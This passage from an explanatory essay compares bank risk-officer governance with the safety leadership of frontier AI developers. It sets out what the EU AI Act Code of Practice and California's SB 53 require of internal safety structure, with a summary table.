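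The studies are compatible if appointing a risk officer does little unless the officer has power. Ellul and Yerramilli measured power, while Pernell and colleagues mainly measured the appointment. Banks can also weaken the post when they need it most. Lehman Brothers replaced its chief risk officer in 2007 while it was exceeding its own risk limits, and collapsed the next year. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022.

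Since 2014 the Federal Reserve has required the risk officer of a large bank to report both to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. The officer stays close enough to the business to know what is happening, and can take concerns to the board. An AI company could give its head of safety the same two reporting lines, and let only the board dismiss that person. But risk officers can use daily estimates of possible losses, based on long records of prices and defaults. Without such figures, a head of safety has to persuade the board with judgements that the head of research can dispute.

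### What the law requires

European and Californian rules now cover how a frontier developer organises its safety work, though in very different levels of detail. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter, they agree to assign responsibilities for severe risks at every level of the organisation, provide the resources to carry them out and promote a healthy risk culture.

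The code separates four duties, which closely match the three lines of defence with the board above them. A board committee or another independent body oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research own the risks, and another executive, outside research and products, monitors them. Someone such as the head of internal audit gives the board assurance that the system works. A company that assigns the duties this way counts as meeting this part of the commitment, but it may assign them differently if it can justify doing so.

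A vice-president of research and safety would fit the code's description of an executive who owns risks, but not of the one who monitors them. OpenAI could comply by giving the monitoring duty to someone else. Its public account of how it meets the code dates from May 2026, before it created the post.

The code lists staff, money, information and computing power as resources, but the company decides how much of each is appropriate. The code also gives signs for judging the company's culture, including whether staff who assess risks have enough independence, whether they say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and whether the company acts on internal reports. These signs are harder to fake than a statement of values, but the company runs the surveys itself.

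California's Senate Bill 53 has fewer requirements about structure. A large developer must describe in its published framework the "internal governance practices" it uses to ensure it carries out the framework's other processes. It must also describe how it reviews risk assessments before a release and how it uses outside assessors. The bill does not require a safety officer, a board committee or a separate reporting line, so a company could put all its safety staff under the head of research and still comply, as long as it publishes its practices and follows them. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

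The statute does require the company to send its officers and directors, at least once a quarter, the reports that staff make through the anonymous channel and the company's responses, unless a report accuses an officer or director. An embedded tester could reach the board this way without a manager's permission, but launches may be less than a quarter apart.

| Question | European code | California's law |
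|---|---|---|
| Who owns the risks? | Executives who run research or products | The company decides |
| Must an executive outside research monitor them? | Yes, or the company must justify an alternative | No |
| How much staff and computing time? | "Appropriate" amounts, which the company judges | Not specified |
| Who checks the system? | Internal audit or an equivalent, with outside help where appropriate | The company describes its use of outside assessors |
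| How do concerns reach the board? | Through oversight and assurance roles | Quarterly summaries from the anonymous channel |
| Who can stop a launch? | The company decides | The company decides |

Neither set of rules gives the head of safety a veto. The code forbids signatories from releasing models whose risks they have judged unacceptable, but each company chooses who makes that judgement and how people who disagree can appeal.
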